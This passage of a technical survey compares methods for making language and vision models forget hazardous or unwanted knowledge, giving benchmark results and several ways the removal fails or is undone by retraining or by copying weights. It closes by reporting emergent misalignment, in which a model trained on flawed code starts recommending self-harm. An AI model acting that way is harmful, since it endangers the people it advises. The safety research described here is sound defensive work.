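| Llama-3-8B Instruct | None | 71.3% | 46.7% | 63.7% | 3.6 |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | RMU | 46.2% | 31.9% | 56.5% | 3.0 |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | ELM | 32.2% | 27.2% | 61.6% | 7.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 82.7% | 61.8% | 80.8% | 3.2 |
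| Qwen2.5-32B | ELM, no fluency loss | 32.7% | 27.5% | 78.8% | 5.1 |
| Llama-3-70B | None | 82.4% | 54.8% | 77.7% | 2.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | ELM, no fluency loss | 32.1% | 28.0% | 75.7% | 4.3 |

On Zephyr, ELM and RMU remove about the same amount of knowledge, and the main difference is that ELM's text is more fluent. ELM removes more than RMU on the Llama models, for which Gandikota and colleagues had to tune RMU themselves. ELM's fluency loss term wasn't needed for the two largest models, and Gandikota and colleagues suggest this is because larger models distinguish expert from novice writing more precisely.

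They also removed or replaced parts of the method on Zephyr:

| Version | Biosecurity | MMLU | Reverse perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 29.7% | 56.6% | 11.0 |
| No erasing loss | 64.8% | 58.0% | 2.7 |
| No retaining loss | 24.3% | 23.6% | 22.0 |
| No fluency loss | 27.6% | 55.7% | 29.8 |
| Random target in the erasing loss | 57.9% | 57.8% | 10.9 |

The last row is the best evidence that the expert and novice prefixes matter, since a random target removed little biosecurity knowledge. But for cybersecurity, a random target worked nearly as well as the real one (28.7 percent with the random target and 27.2 percent with the real one).

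Reverse perplexity is a limited measure, because predictable text gets a good score whether or not it makes sense. After RMU, the base version of Llama-3-8B scored 4.1, better than the original model's 9.1, even though its MMLU had fallen from 62.1 to 40.1 percent. The measure also doesn't account for whether an answer is relevant. When Gandikota and colleagues asked Zephyr about the role of a viral protein in cancer, the ELM version gave an answer that drifted to computer viruses and video games. A real novice would have admitted to not knowing, so anyone talking to this model would soon notice that someone had tampered with it.

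ELM did less well on the Harry Potter books. Accuracy on the four-option questions fell from 66.4 to 38.3 percent, far lower than the 58.6 percent of *Who's Harry Potter?* but still above chance. RMU lowered it to 51.0 percent, again without an exhaustive search for settings. Some of the knowledge ELM removes returns after further training on the forget text.

### Subjects with both harmful and legitimate uses

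When a subject has both harmful and legitimate uses, as computer security does, text from the forget set and text worth keeping produce similar activations. General retain text, such as encyclopedia articles, then does little to protect the legitimate use. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, October 2026) presents a method that protects it by restricting the weight update.

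The method runs harmless questions from the same field through the model and records the activations h that enter a weight matrix. It averages the products hhᵀ, finds the main directions V of the result, and keeps enough of them to account for 95 percent of the activations' average squared length. The projection

P = I − VVᵀ

removes those directions. Fine-tuning may then change W only to W + ΔW·P. For any activation made up entirely of the protected directions, Ph is zero, so the output of that matrix does not change at all. If harmless activations lie along (1, 0) and a harmful one is (0.8, 0.6), the update receives only (0, 0.6) of the harmful one. It can alter the response to that part and leaves the shared part alone.

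Within this limit, Ronchetti trains a low-rank adapter by gradient ascent on hazardous text, with the loss

−c · tanh(ℓ/c),

where ℓ is the usual prediction loss and c is 5. The tanh function levels off as ℓ grows, so the updates fade much as they do in NPO. The adapter changes only the attention layers in the last quarter of the network.

Ronchetti tested four small models. The first pair of columns below shows how often they complied with harmful requests.

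| Model | Harmful requests, before | After | WMDP cybersecurity, before | After | MMLU, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.5% | 3.9% | 49.3% | 48.0% | 73.9% | 72.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 30.6% | 23.3% | 41.1% | 40.6% | 57.1% | 56.3% |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 78.0% | 66.9% | 38.4% | 28.1% | 52.4% | 32.3% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 98.8% | 99.6% | 42.7% | 42.1% | 58.0% | 58.2% |

Qwen complied with far fewer harmful requests but lost almost none of the knowledge that WMDP tests. Granite did lose that knowledge, along with much of its general knowledge. SmolLM almost never refused a request before or after the training. Ronchetti concludes that the method mainly strengthens a model's existing tendency to refuse. All four models still answered at least 99.6 percent of harmless questions from the same field, but this figure counts any answer that isn't a refusal, correct or not. Ronchetti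 did not compare the method with RMU or NPO.

### Dependence on the form of the prompt

Refusals can depend on what comes before the request. In a further test of Qwen, the unlearned model complied with 1.5 percent of harmful requests given alone, but with 15.8 percent when one harmless question and its answer came first in the prompt.

Nag, Das and colleagues (2026), in *MPSelectTune*, train against this kind of variation. They build 12 types of prompt, which contain between two and five worked examples chosen in one of three ways: at random, half by similarity to the test question and half at random, or half similar and half dissimilar. Every prompt asks for two answers, one the model should keep giving correctly and one it should lose, such as a person's profession and gender. The loss rewards correct professions, the required answer format and ordinary next-word prediction. For gender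 it adds

1 − 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)),

where ℓ is the prediction loss on the gender label. This term falls as the model gets gender wrong more often, but never below zero, so it cannot run away as gradient ascent does.

Training on all 12 types of prompt reduced Llama-2's average accuracy on gender from 93.4 to 61.6 percent on the same collection of biographies as in the LEACE experiments. Accuracy ranged from 49.6 percent with one type to 72.1 percent with another. MPSelectTune therefore adds a second stage, which finds the type with the highest gender accuracy and trains on that type alone. The average fell to 55.6 percent and the maximum to 62.7, while accuracy on professions stayed at 99.8 percent. When Nag and colleagues trained on half of the types and tested on the others, gender accuracy averaged 56.3 percent, so the effect extended to prompts not used in training. However, the 12 types are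 all variations on one template, and a question in Russian would differ from them much more than they differ from each other.

The loss also rewards wrong answers rather than uncertain ones. In one published example, the model from the first stage labelled a painter as male even though the biography referred to the painter as "her".

Nag and colleagues also tried to remove biosecurity knowledge while keeping general science. On Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell from 61.3 to 29.9 percent on the WMDP questions and by less than a point on MMLU. They report a slightly better result than ELM's, but the ELM scores they list match those Gandikota and colleagues published for Llama-3-8B Instruct, a different model with different starting scores. Llama-2 already scored near chance on the WMDP questions before unlearning, and its MMLU accuracy fell from 43.9 to 24.3 percent. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same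 data lowered MMLU accuracy almost as much, so the unlearning term was probably not the cause.

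## Editing the weights that encode a concept

Fine-tuning on a forget set changes whichever weights lower the loss, whether or not they hold the concept. Locate-then-edit methods first search for the features that represent the concept, and change only the weights that produce those features. If the knowledge is stored in those weights, the edit should do less damage elsewhere and be harder to undo. *PEAK* (2026) notes that most erasure methods based on sparse autoencoders only intervene while the model is running. Anyone who has the weights can skip that intervention, so the methods below change the model itself.

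### PISCES: rewriting stored vectors

An MLP layer's output is a weighted sum a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … of stored vectors, and PISCES, the method from Gur-Arieh and colleagues, edits those vectors. PISCES uses a sparse autoencoder that somebody has already trained on the layer's outputs. Since those outputs are sums of stored vectors, the same autoencoder can also split each stored vector into features. The method then has five steps:

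1. Collect words for the concept. For "Culture of Greece", the researchers picked "Greek", "Greece" and "Athens" by hand, mostly from a list of the most distinctive words in the forget set. A program added spelling variants and words with similar embeddings.
2. Choose the features. Multiplying a feature's direction by the model's output matrix gives a score for every token, which reveals the words the feature promotes or suppresses. A program keeps features with more than four of the collected words at either extreme, and a person checks the list. The researchers kept a feature for "Greek", "Greeks" and "Greece", but rejected one that listed "Greece" beside "Italians", "Americans" and "Egyptians". They also dropped any feature whose removal clearly lowered the MMLU score.
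3. Select the stored vectors. If m̂ is the feature's greatest strength in any stored vector, the method selects every vector in which its strength is at least τm̂.
4. Set the feature's strength to −μm̂ in the selected vectors.
5. Decode the changed features into a new vector and overwrite the old one.

Suppose a Harry Potter feature has strengths 10, 6 and 1 in three stored vectors. With τ = 0.5 the cut-off is 5, so the method edits the first two vectors. With μ = 4 it sets the feature's strength in both to −40. If a text activates the first vector with a = 0.2, that vector added 2 units of the feature to the layer's output before the edit and subtracts 8 after it. The edited weights therefore push the output away from the concept, as ESD does in image generators, rather than only removing the concept's contribution.

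The threshold τ matters because decoding never reproduces a vector exactly, and small errors in thousands of vectors would add up. The sign of the setting also matters, because a model sometimes uses a stored vector with a negative a, and a negative setting would then strengthen the concept. PISCES runs the forget text through the model to find the usual sign of a for each vector and reverses the edit where necessary.

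Gur-Arieh and colleagues erased 11 concepts, including Harry Potter, golf, guns and uranium, from instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They tested each concept with 50 open questions and also tested similar subjects, such as *The Lord of the Rings* for Harry Potter. For the relearning test, they trained the edited model further on text that was about the concept but did not contain the answers. The table gives scores as percentages of the unedited model's score.

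| Model | Method | Target concept | Similar subjects | MMLU | Target after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 85.4 |
| Gemma | RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| Gemma | PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| Llama | ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 103.1 |
| Llama | RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| Llama | PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |

On Llama, PISCES and RMU perform about equally well until relearning, after which the RMU model has almost all its knowledge back and the PISCES model has about two thirds. MEMIT, an older method for editing collections of facts, resisted relearning as well as PISCES did on Gemma (52.1 percent), but it had cut the MMLU score to 57 percent of its original value.

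PISCES also took about a fifth of the computation of ELM or RMU to remove one concept from Gemma. Removing ten concepts took hardly more, because every concept can use the same scores from step 2. These figures exclude the computation needed to train the autoencoder, which is considerable.

### CRISP: fine-tuning the model to quiet the features

PISCES changes a stored vector for every text that activates it. Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *CRISP*, instead train the model to keep the chosen features quiet in hazardous text and leave them alone elsewhere. Their method needs no list of words. For each feature it counts the tokens that activate it in the forget set, subtracts the count for the retain set, and keeps the features with the largest differences. From these it selects the ones for which

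total activation on forget text / total activation on retain text

exceeds a threshold. It then trains a low-rank adapter on a weighted sum of three losses:

- the average activation of the selected features on forget text, plus a multiple of the average activation of all features
- the squared distance between the new and the original activations on retain text
- the same distance, at the last layer, on 20 harmless sentences about the subject

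The third loss is meant to keep the model fluent on the subject. The table shows the results for biosecurity on Llama 3.1 8B, using the best of 200 settings for each method. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, rated fluency from 0 to 2.

| Method | WMDP biosecurity | School and college biology | MMLU | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3% | 76.8% | 61.2% | 1.24 |
| ELM | 41.4% | 62.2% | 55.3% | 0.25 |
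| RMU | 34.5% | 67.8% | 59.5% | 0.56 |
| CRISP | 30.9% | 74.1% | 60.3% | 0.77 |

CRISP lowered the score on ordinary biology by less than three points, while RMU lowered it by nine. Given a sentence about viral replication and host cells to continue, the RMU model produced gibberish, the ELM model produced a refusal, and the CRISP model produced more text about viral proteins. When the three methods were used to remove cybersecurity knowledge from Llama, their scores on ordinary computer science were within two points of each other. When they were used to remove knowledge of Harry Potter from the same model, CRISP left the least (29.5 percent on four-option questions, against 34.2 for RMU), but RMU's text was more fluent.

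### EMBER: the concept's share of a token embedding

Both methods leave the embedding matrix alone, the table in which a language model looks up a starting vector for each token. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, suspected that part of a concept is stored there and helps the model relearn it. Their method, EMBER, takes the tokens that occur in 300 sentences about the concept and 300 unrelated ones from Wikipedia, puts their embeddings into the columns of a matrix E, and looks for two matrices such that

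E ≈ ZY.

The columns z₁, z₂, … of Z are features, 100 for Gemma and 200 for Llama. The entry Yᵢₜ is the amount of feature i in token t. The algorithm alternates between updating Z and Y. After each update of Y, it keeps only the largest 1 percent of each feature's entries, so that each feature is present in only a small group of tokens.

A feature is a candidate if its average amount in tokens found only in the concept's sentences is at least twice its average in tokens found only in the others. A language model then describes the candidate's tokens without being told the concept, and in a separate step judges whether the description fits. Naming the concept at the start would invite it to read Harry Potter into any feature containing "magic". For the set F of features that pass, EMBER changes each affected embedding to

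eₜ − δ Σ_{i∈F} Yᵢₜzᵢ.

Suppose the feature for English first names is z₁ = (1, 0) and the feature for Harry Potter is z₂ = (0.6, 0.8). If "Harry" is 2z₁ + z₂ = (2.6, 0.8), then the edit with δ = 1 leaves exactly the first-name part, (2, 0). It reduces "Hogwarts", at 3z₂, to zero. Projecting z₂ out of "Harry" would instead give (1.28, −0.96) and shorten the first-name part by a fifth, because the two features overlap. Real embeddings also have a remainder that the factorization doesn't explain, and the edit doesn't remove any information about the concept from that remainder.

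After such an edit, Gemma could still describe Prince Harry but asked for more context when questioned about the main character of Harry Potter. Edited models have more trouble with words that belong mainly to the concept. After Valentine's Day was erased, Llama described the scent of a rose normally but fell into a repetitive loop when asked for a romantic film. EMBER edited at most 174 tokens per concept, about 0.14 percent of the vocabulary.

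### Factorizing the layers as well

EMBER is meant to supplement an edit to the MLP layers. Suslik and colleagues combined it with RMU, CRISP and their own factorization method for those layers. That method builds on *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* by Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), who factorize the neurons' activations, which are the numbers a in the layer's weighted sum. They collect these activations for many tokens in a matrix A and write A ≈ ZY, where no entry of Y may be negative. This is called semi-nonnegative matrix factorization (SNMF). Each resulting feature is a small group of neurons that tend to be active together, and features can only add up, never cancel.

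In tests by Shafran and colleagues, SNMF features matched public sparse autoencoders at detecting concepts and were better at steering the model's text towards them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, cautions that large-scale comparisons are still scarce. Shafran and colleagues also found that the features for different weekdays share a core of neurons and each have a few of their own, so editing every neuron in Monday's group would also affect Tuesday.

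Suslik and colleagues erase a concept by finding the input direction that most activates a feature's neurons and the direction those neurons write to the output, then projecting both out of the neurons' weights. The edit changes under 3 percent of the MLP neurons in Gemma and under 5 percent in Llama.

The next table gives their results for Llama, averaged over 18 concepts. The questions about the target and similar subjects have four options, so random guessing would score about 25 percent.

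| Method | Target | Similar subjects | MMLU | Target after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 92.4% | 65.0% | – |
| RMU | 22.8% | 78.0% | 62.2% | 70% |
| RMU + EMBER | 22.2% | 81.6% | 62.0% | 47% |
| CRISP | 36.9% | 76.6% | 59.3% | 76% |
| CRISP + EMBER | 26.9% | 79.2% | 60.4% | 52% |
| SNMF + EMBER | 29.1% | 76.4% | 60.4% | 35% |

CRISP's model regained most of the lost knowledge, so its fine-tuning had largely suppressed that knowledge rather than removed it. The full factorization method ended only ten points above guessing, but it lost 16 points on similar subjects. It had no such lead on Gemma, where it ended at about 44 percent after relearning, slightly worse than CRISP with EMBER at 42.

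EMBER's success doesn't establish how much knowledge the embeddings store. Alone, it lowered Llama's accuracy on the target from 84.4 to 45.8 percent. Replacing the same tokens' embeddings with the average embedding, which removes everything specific to them, lowered it only to 69.6 percent. If EMBER worked only by removing information, this replacement should have worked at least as well. The strength δ probably accounts for the difference. Erasure kept improving quickly until δ was about 50, and at that setting "Harry" in the example would become 2z₁ − 49z₂. Such an embedding seems more likely to give later layers wrong information than no information. Random changes to the same embeddings also had much less effect than EMBER, so the direction of the change matters too.

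EMBER's edit also has a loophole in Gemma, which originally uses one matrix both to look up tokens and to score its output. EMBER edits only the copy used for input, because changing the output copy badly damaged the generated text. Anyone with the weights could therefore undo the edit by copying the output matrix over the input one. Models with two separate matrices, such as Llama 3.1 8B, don't have this problem. In every model, the edit covers only tokens in the English sample, so a question in another language may still elicit the concept.

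### Recognising an answer and producing one

PISCES chooses features by the words they promote, so it may affect what a model writes more than what it can recognise. Suslik and Geva, who had both worked on PISCES, tested this with Shafran on eight concepts. They asked each question in both open-ended and multiple-choice form, with four options in the latter, and selected each method's settings separately for each form. The table shows Llama's accuracy on questions about the target concept.

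| Method | Tuned on four options: four options | Tuned on four options: open | Tuned on open answers: four options | Tuned on open answers: open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 74.5% | 86.2% | 74.5% |
| PISCES | 51.5% | 5.3% | 76.0% | 11.0% |
| CRISP | 38.3% | 5.5% | 61.0% | 13.8% |
| RMU | 25.2% | 4.8% | 24.2% | 3.5% |
| SNMF + EMBER | 30.0% | 4.8% | 40.8% | 8.5% |

When its settings were chosen on open questions, PISCES stopped the model from producing most answers, but the model could still pick three quarters of them from a list. The low target scores in the original PISCES experiments came from open questions, so they give little indication of whether the model could still recognize the answers. Settings chosen on four-option questions also work for open ones, but the reverse often fails, so four-option questions are safer for tuning. Low scores on both forms are still weak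 evidence of removal. RMU brought accuracy close to chance on four-option questions and close to zero on open ones, but its model regained about 47 percentage points in the relearning test on all 18 concepts, compared with 39 for CRISP's.

### ICED: images as sums of named concepts

A picture of an aeroplane usually also shows sky, so making a model forget only the aeroplane requires separating the two. *ICED* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does this for CLIP, a vision-language model that turns pictures and texts into vectors in one shared space and classifies a picture by finding the closest text. The features in *ICED* have names from the start, because ChatGPT lists the objects, attributes and backgrounds in each picture of the forget set. A program then merges duplicates and drops rare entries. About 500 concepts were enough in one experiment.

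CLIP's text encoder turns each name into a vector, and these vectors form the columns of a matrix C. Picture and text vectors occupy somewhat different parts of the space, so the method first subtracts the average of each kind. For a centred picture vector z, it then finds the weights w ≥ 0 that minimise

‖Cw − z‖² + λ‖w‖₁.

A picture's vector might be written as 0.5 aeroplane, 0.3 sky and 0.1 runway. To forget aeroplanes, the method sets the weights of "aeroplane" and its synonyms to zero, rebuilds the vector from the rest, and fine-tunes the image encoder with a loss that brings its output close to the rebuilt vector. A second loss reduces the similarity between the reconstructed part of the picture's vector and the remainder. A third is CLIP's usual training loss on retained pictures.

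Lin and colleagues also prove a condition under which removing the target's weights is selective. Suppose a text query for the target has a similarity of at least α with every target concept, and a query for something else has a similarity of at most η, in absolute value, with each of them. If the target's weights sum to W, removing them lowers the target's score by at least αW and changes the other query's score by at most ηW. The removal is therefore selective if α is much larger than η.

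In the example, W is 0.5. With α = 0.9, the score for "aeroplane" falls by at least 0.45. If "sky" has a similarity of 0.1 with the aeroplane concepts, its score changes by at most 0.05, but the score for "helicopter", with a similarity of 0.7, could change by up to 0.35. The score for "aeroplane" may stay above zero if the remaining concepts, such as "runway", resemble it. The theorem describes the ideal edited vector, and fine-tuning only moves the network towards it.

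On CIFAR-10, accuracy on aeroplanes fell from 54.1 to 1.2 percent in one version of CLIP, while accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than two points. Accuracy on the other nine classes rose from 66.6 to 74.6 percent, probably because the third loss trained the model on them. With only the loss that separates the vectors, the method removed aeroplanes completely, but accuracy on the other classes fell to 40.5 percent. The method also worked on box turtles, whose close relatives were in the retain set. Accuracy on box turtles fell from 68.0 to 1.2 percent, and accuracy on the retained subgroups rose by two points. Lin and colleagues judged forgetting by how the edited model classified and retrieved pictures, and these tests cannot distinguish suppression from removal.

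### An edit is only as good as its features

Across 11 concepts in Gemma, Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the better the selected features matched the concept, the less knowledge survived the edit (a correlation of −0.72). PISCES did best on golf, baseball and the Republic of Ireland, which had clear features, and worse on uranium, which didn't. Adding more features doesn't solve this, because the model's MMLU score after the edit tended to be lower for concepts with many selected features.

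The method used to find a concept's features can greatly affect how well the concept is erased. When Suslik and colleagues applied a public sparse autoencoder to Gemma's embeddings, it yielded usable features for only four of eight concepts. For Harry Potter, it found magic and witchcraft, whereas factorization had found a cluster of names such as Hogwarts and Dumbledore. Autoencoders trained on the embeddings found more features but still erased far less than factorization, even when they changed about as many tokens, probably because the vocabulary is too small a training set for them. Factorization is sensitive to the number of features. In a test on eight concepts with Llama, using 200 features reduced accuracy on the target to 28 percent, but using 400 reduced it only to 54 percent.

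Labels can mislead the person or model choosing features. In Gemma, CRISP's activation counts picked out one feature that a public database describes as being about flowers and another described as being about financial crises. The first was also active on text about viral genomes, and the second on text about poisonings and terrorism. A reviewer going by the descriptions would have rejected both, and Ashuach and colleagues think the features may really mix these subjects. Gemma's MMLU score did not fall, so suppressing them did no obvious harm. In EMBER, each verdict matters a lot because few embedding features remain after the language model's check: one for Harry Potter in each of the two models, and an average of 1.7 per concept in Gemma and 2.6 in Llama.

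The result of an edit also depends on how researchers locate the knowledge. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) compares two ways of finding the parts of a model that encode which sport an athlete plays. One traces which parts most affect the answer. The other finds the layers where a probe's accuracy at reading the sport rises sharply, which suggests that the model retrieves the fact there. Editing the parts found by the first method may stop the model from answering one form of the question but leave it able to answer others, much as PISCES left knowledge accessible through four-option questions.

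Some of the difficulty comes from how the model represents knowledge, and no search for features can remove it. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and three unlearning algorithms the same and varied only the model. Unlearning consistently did less damage to the retained knowledge in models that represented it more separately from the forgotten knowledge.

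Researchers normally do not know which weights hold a piece of knowledge, so they cannot check whether a method found the right ones. *LACUNA* (2026) cites evidence from 2025 that editing the weights picked out by localization methods did not cause unlearning to succeed. Using one such method to grade another would measure only whether they agree. *LACUNA* therefore builds test models in which the researchers decide where the knowledge will be stored before training on it, which gives unlearning methods a known target.

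## Keeping a concept out, or confined, during training

A developer who trains a model from scratch can leave a concept out of the training data, or decide in advance which weights will store it, and so avoid having to search for the concept's weights afterwards. The developer must do this before an expensive training run, and if they overlook a concept, they must train again or fall back on unlearning.

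### Filtering the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, after filtering out text related to biological weapons. A program first searched each document for words from a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from about 24,000 documents on hazardous biology. Documents with fewer than two of these words, more than 90 percent of the total, were kept. The rest went through a small classifier, and those it labeled hazardous were removed. Running the classifier took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training.

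The strictest filter skipped the classifier and discarded every document the blocklist caught, 8 to 9 percent of the total. This did not noticeably reduce general knowledge. Measuring the loss of hazardous knowledge was harder, because always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent on the WMDP biosecurity questions. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models scored no better than chance on it. On four-option questions, filtering removed somewhat less hazardous knowledge than circuit breaking, a fine-tuning method that scrambles the activations for hazardous text much as RMU does.

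Filtering did best on durability. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of text on hazardous biology, whereas several hundred steps or fewer had undone earlier safeguards. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats.

The filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and an abstract together. A company that keeps its model on its own servers could benefit from this weakness by giving only trusted users access to a database of sensitive papers.

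Filters also discard a lot of harmless text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, point out that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* catches 98 percent of hazardous documents, but only 44 percent of the documents it flags are hazardous. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, discard less by filtering single tokens. Their method skips the training update for each flagged token, and one version also replaces the token with a placeholder. The rest of the document stays in.

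They tested this by removing medicine while keeping biology. Their largest model had 1.8 billion weights. When they trained it on text with tokens replaced, a model trained on unfiltered text with only 1/7,000 of the computation predicted medical papers equally well. When they dropped whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew. The token-filtered models were also easier to train to refuse medical questions than an unfiltered model, so a model may not need to know much about a subject to recognise it.

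Filtering was less durable in *DETER* (November 2026), where a filtered model with about a billion weights needed only 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. The paper's own method, which adds training steps that push against learning medical text, raised the figure to 2.09 million tokens. These results don't directly contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because a model may pick up the style and vocabulary of medical papers long before it can answer hard questions. But they suggest that the durability of filtering depends heavily on the subject and the test.

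*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) shows that slow relearning does not prove that the information is missing. Different weights can compute the same function but respond differently to training. For example, doubling one matrix and halving the next leaves their product unchanged, but it changes how far each training step moves the output. In the paper's experiment, rewriting the attention weights of a *Deep Ignorance* model without changing the function it computed, and without further training, reversed which of two models relearned faster.

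A model may also piece together an excluded concept from the rest of its training data. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that image generators trained without any pictures labelled unsafe still produced unsafe pictures 16.6 percent of the time in one set of tests. Fine-tuning them on safe pictures alone raised the rate to 25.3 percent. The paper argues that unsafe pictures missed by the filter do not explain the result.

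### Confining a concept to chosen weights

Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *Position* that a filter can remove a concept completely only if it finds nearly every example that teaches it. Gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) describe in *Gradient Routing*, tolerates more mistakes. The developer reserves part of the network for the unwanted concept, marks some examples of it, and lets those examples change only the reserved part. After training, the developer deletes that part.

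Every example still passes through the whole network. In the simplest version, training changes a weight w by the rule

w ← w − εmg,

where g is the gradient and ε the step size. The mask m is 1 if this example may change this weight and 0 if not.

A small calculation shows why the method can still work when some examples are unmarked. Suppose predicting a fact requires an output of 1. The reserved part contributes f, the rest of the network contributes r, and the loss is ½(1 − f − r)². Both contributions start at zero. Marked examples raise f to 0.9 and leave r unchanged. Training on unmarked examples of the same fact then starts with an error of only 0.1. If f and r share the correction equally, r ends at 0.05, so only 0.05 remains after the developer deletes the reserved part. If the developer had filtered out the marked examples instead, training on the unmarked ones would start with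 an error of 1 and could raise r to 1.

Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. In one experiment, they routed the token "California" to one coordinate of a language model's activations. Afterwards that coordinate was also strongly associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, which they had not routed there.

They also trained a small model on children's stories and tried to remove stories about trees and forests. When some of these stories were unmarked, gradient routing removed more than filtering did. When all of them were marked, the removal lasted better with filtering. Routing also made the model worse at other stories, more so as more text was routed.

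In a larger model, with 0.7 billion weights, they routed 20 tokens related to virology. Deleting the reserved units at first raised the prediction loss more on ordinary web text (by 1.94) than on hazardous biology (by 1.69). They repaired the model with a little ordinary training and then trained it on two hazardous documents. Afterward, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on hazardous biology and 0.03 above it on ordinary text.

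Shilov and colleagues reduce this damage with selective gradient masking. The original version of gradient routing blocks gradients at the activations, which also disturbs the gradients for earlier layers. Selective gradient masking applies the mask directly to the weights, as in the formula above, and it treats three kinds of text differently:

| Text | Reserved weights | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
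| Marked as the unwanted concept | Change | Stay fixed |
| Unmarked | Change | Change |
| Marked as safe | Switched off | Change |

Training on safe text with the reserved weights switched off prepares the rest of the network to work without them.

Shilov and colleagues trained a model on English and Spanish stories and tried to remove Spanish, to measure how much an unmarked example teaches the rest of the network. In one run, they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unmarked. After deletion, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, a leakage of less than 1 percent. With filtering, the model would have learned from all 144 million unmarked tokens. Leakage stayed at or below 2 percent when up to 40 percent of the Spanish was unmarked, and it was lower in larger models, although the largest had only 64 million weights.

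They then trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and removed biology. The table shows how much biology text each model needed before it could predict biology text as well as a model trained on everything.

| Method | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| RMU after training | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Also filtering out medicine, chemistry and earth science | 92 million |
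| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

The model trained with selective gradient masking took as long to relearn the removed knowledge as the one trained with the stricter filter, and it kept more knowledge of chemistry, medicine and earth science. However, masking slowed the learning of general knowledge by 5 to 6 percent, and the resulting model was slightly weaker overall. After Shilov and colleagues adjusted for that weakness, the model's recovery of the removed knowledge in the later stages resembled that of the model trained with the weaker filter. They measured only how well these small models predicted text, so it is unclear whether the method would remove a dangerous ability from a large model.

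A single training run yields two models, which is a practical advantage over filtering. The developer could give the complete model to trusted biosecurity researchers and release the other. Like a filtered model, the released one could probably still use information supplied in a prompt.

### Distilling an unlearned model into a new one

A developer who has already trained a model on all the data can still gain some of this durability through distillation, which trains one network, the student, to copy the outputs of another, the teacher. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first tested whether perfect outputs are enough for durable unlearning. They trained one small model on English and Korean text, and another on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English model's token probabilities on text in both languages, until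 their outputs were almost indistinguishable.

When they trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A student that started from random weights and copied the same English model learned Korean about as slowly as its teacher. The students had practically the same outputs, so the difference must come from what remained in the formerly bilingual model's weights. An experiment with multiplication and division gave the same result.

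In practice no such ideal teacher exists, so Lee and colleagues used an unlearned model. This teacher may still encode Korean, but its outputs no longer show it, and a student that starts from random weights learns only from those outputs. Distillation can therefore turn suppression into something close to removal. It worked with three unlearning methods, though less well when the teacher was poor. On arithmetic, the teacher produced with RMU solved only 62 percent of addition and subtraction problems, a skill it was meant to keep. Its student resisted relearning better than the teacher did, but not as well as students of better teachers.

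Training a student from random weights costs a great deal of computation. UNDO, a cheaper variant, damages the unlearned model and uses it as the student. Each weight becomes

θ_new = (1 − α)θ_old + αβN,

where N is random noise. Suppose a weight is 2 and the noise is 0.5. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the new weight is 0.8 + 0.03 = 0.83. Distillation then repairs the damaged model until it regains at least 95 percent of the teacher's performance on what it should keep. A larger α destroys more of the hidden knowledge and makes the repair longer. The value of β matters much less, and merely shrinking the weights can be enough.

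At its strongest settings, UNDO matched the durability of retraining on perfectly filtered data while using 60 to 80 percent of the computation. Only 0.01 percent of the training data needed labels, because the distillation uses unlabelled text. For a developer who cannot label billions of documents, this probably matters more than the saved computation. Companies that distil large models into smaller ones to make them cheaper to run can apply unlearning to the large model first with little extra work.

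The results on a real model were weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma 2 2B to remove the knowledge that WMDP tests. It slowed relearning, but the MMLU score fell by nearly five points, and some other methods offered a similar balance between durability and general knowledge. Lee and colleagues blame the short repair, which used only 0.015 percent as much data as Gemma's original training.

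### Blocking a disposition during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on a narrow dataset can teach a model a much broader disposition. For instance, a model trained to write code with hidden security flaws may start recommending self-harm to people who ask for everyday advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The developer wants the model to learn the task without the disposition, so discarding the data is not a solution.

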